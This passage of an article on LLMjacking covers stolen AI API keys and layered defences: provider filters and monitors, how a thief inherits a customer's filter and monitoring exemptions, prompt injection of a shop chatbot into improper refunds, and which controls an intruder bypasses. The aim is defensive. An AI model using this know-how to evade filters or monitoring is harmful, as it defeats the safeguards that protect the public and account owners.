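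Some attacks may still have extracted one or two dangerous answers, which wouldn't meet the standard of eight. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own product. Still, the two papers suggest that a filter can become stricter and cheaper to run while refusing fewer honest users.

OpenAI published a comparable test in April 2025, in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. Its monitor, a reasoning model, caught 98.7% of 309 conversations that testers had marked as unsafe, missing four. OpenAI acknowledges that the test didn't simulate attackers who change their approach after a block, which people with stolen keys have good reason to do. The result also doesn't show how many harmless requests the monitor would block.

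None of these figures applies to LLMjacking as a whole. A filter against weapons instructions shouldn't block a program that sorts tax records, and it wouldn't stop most of the role-play that Sysdig found. The filter protects the public from the worst uses of a stolen key, but the owner still needs to cap spending and revoke the key.

### A thief inherits the owner's exemptions

Some customers need weaker filters. In one case described on Microsoft's support forum, Azure's filter was blocking phrases that clinicians had to use in medical transcripts. The answer advised the organisation to apply for modified filters and submit risk assessments, plans for encrypted storage, and evidence that only authorised clinicians have access.

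All of this helps Microsoft judge the organisation, but the exemption covers a thief's requests as well as a doctor's. If the organisation has switched a filter off, that filter won't block any of the thief's requests, and the model's refusals become the main obstacle.

An exemption from monitoring can make this worse. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer has modified monitoring and nobody reviews flagged content. A hospital might have good reasons for both exemptions, because its prompts contain medical records and its doctors discuss injuries. The hospital's key would be unusually useful to someone who wants violent content and doesn't want Microsoft's staff to read the prompts.

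A list of approved network addresses, like the one OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, would make the hospital's key much less useful to a thief.

Customers can reduce the risk themselves by separating exempt work from other work. The hospital could put its transcription service in its own Azure resource, disable API keys there, and run its public appointment chatbot in another resource with the standard filters. A leaked chatbot key would then give no access to the exempt deployment. A separate deployment in the same resource wouldn't be enough, because an API key works for every deployment in its resource.

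Providers could make approval for modified filters depend on how the customer protects access as well as on what it intends to do. Microsoft, for example, could require these customers to use short-lived credentials.

### Five layers for the shop's chatbot

Suppose the shop hosts its chatbot on Amazon's cloud and uses a Bedrock model. It could combine these controls:

1. **A private route to the model.** AWS offers private endpoints, which connect the shop's servers to Bedrock without using the public internet. The shop allows its model calls only through this route, so a credential that someone copies to a computer elsewhere doesn't work.
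2. **One permitted caller.** Only the chatbot's cloud identity may call the model, and only the model it needs. The chatbot gets its credentials through a token exchange, so there is no fixed key to copy.
3. **A filter tied to that identity.** The identity's access policy names the shop's guardrail and its version. Any program that uses the identity has to use the filter.
4. **No right to change the filter.** The chatbot may apply the guardrail but may not create, edit or delete one. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists these as separate permissions, so the shop can grant one without the others.
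5. **Approval of actions outside the model.** Ordinary software decides whether the chatbot may carry out an action such as a refund.

AWS explains that the rules on a private endpoint control only the traffic that goes through it. If the chatbot's identity also works over the public internet, a thief can avoid those rules, so the shop also needs a rule on the identity that rejects calls from outside its private network. An organisation-wide rule doesn't bind an identity from an outside account, so if the shop gives a contractor's account access, only the private endpoint's policy applies to it.

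The second and fourth controls depend on the chatbot's developers not sharing its identity. If a developer uses the same identity to adjust guardrails during testing, the chatbot also has permission to adjust them. AWS recommends using separate roles for separate tasks and making changes through an authorised automated pipeline instead of by hand. An intruder would then have to get a change through that pipeline, where a second person can review it.

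The fifth control deals with requests that no content filter would catch because their text is harmless, such as "Please refund my order" from someone who isn't owed a refund. Kenney and colleagues recommend that fixed rules outside the model check each action's destination, type, format and size, and whether the user is entitled to it. They note that no published defence fully prevents prompt injection, so the shop has to assume that someone will eventually get the model to propose a bad action.

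For example, the model might propose a refund of $80 on order 4417. The shop's software checks that the logged-in customer placed that order, that the parcel was late, and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $50, the software then sends the proposal to an employee. Nothing else the model writes can bypass these steps, because the software reads only the order number and the amount.

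Different thefts would get through different parts of this design:

| What the attacker has | What stops or limits them |
|---|---|
| A token copied from a log | The private route rejects calls from outside |
| Control of the chatbot's server | The filter still applies, and the attacker can't change it |
| The ability to manipulate the model through a prompt | The software that approves refunds |
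| An administrator identity in the shop's account | A guardrail enforced from a separate management account |
| The management account | None of the five controls |

An intruder on the chatbot's server gets past both the private route and the restriction on callers, because the intruder is already on the right network and has the right identity. The two controls therefore act as a single layer against that attack. The intruder may also be able to call the refund system directly, unless that system runs on another server and checks the customer's login itself.

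The shop should test the controls by trying to bypass them. It can try to call the model from outside its network, without the guardrail, and in another region, and try to edit the filter using the chatbot's identity. Every attempt should fail. The shop should repeat the test when Amazon adds a new way to call models, because a rule that blocks a list of known actions may not cover the new one. AWS mentions its Converse interface as an example.

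### Delay, wrong refusals and privacy

Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. Checking both the question and the answer would delay a chatbot's reply by 100 to 200 milliseconds, which few customers would notice. Agents can also have checks on each tool call and each tool response. An agent that uses ten tools in turn would then run 22 checks, adding 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

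Wrong refusals are usually the larger drawback. Suppose the chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day, ten of them harmful, and each filter misses 10% of harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the filters' mistakes are independent.

| | Harmful questions stopped | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9 | About 100 |
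| Two filters | 9.9 | About 199 |

The second filter stops less than one extra harmful question a day and blocks 99 more honest customers. If its false-refusal rate were 0.05%, it would block only about five more. The value of another layer therefore depends heavily on its false-refusal rate, which providers publish less often than their success against attacks.

The answer changes for a thief's traffic, much of which may be harmful. This is a reason to work on the filter at the endpoint, which checks traffic from both the chatbot and the thief, before adding a second filter to the chatbot. The shop should also keep its own topic limit, because a provider's general filter doesn't block requests for free programming help.

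AWS charges for each guardrail it enforces, based on how much text the guardrail checks. If someone steals a credential, the account owner would presumably pay to filter the thief's prompts as well as to answer them, but blocking some of the worst prompts is worth the small extra charge.

A filter can check text without storing it. Microsoft stores prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, but says it doesn't store them for content filtering. AWS warns that Bedrock's optional prompt logs contain the user's original text, so card numbers that a guardrail removes from a prompt remain in the log. AWS recommends one role for staff who read a redacted version and a more restricted role for the few who need the original.

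### Why customers should still be able to adjust filters

Giving every customer the same strict filter would prevent a thief from inheriting exemptions with a stolen key, but it would also block many lawful uses. Doctors describe self-harm, moderators review threats, and crime novelists write about murder. A single filter loose enough for their work would be too loose for a children's homework helper.

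Customers who can't get a suitable filter might also switch to running an open-weight model on their own servers. They would then have no filter or abuse monitoring unless they built it themselves, and their servers may be less secure than a large cloud provider's. An approved exemption at least keeps the provider's other checks in place.

The safest compromise is to let any application make its filter stricter, as Bedrock's combined guardrails allow, but let a customer loosen its filter only for a named identity on a private network, with no fixed keys. This would burden small clinics and independent researchers, who may not have staff to set up such a network. Providers could give them a ready-made configuration, and could allow modest loosening, such as a higher threshold for violence in fiction, without the full set of requirements.
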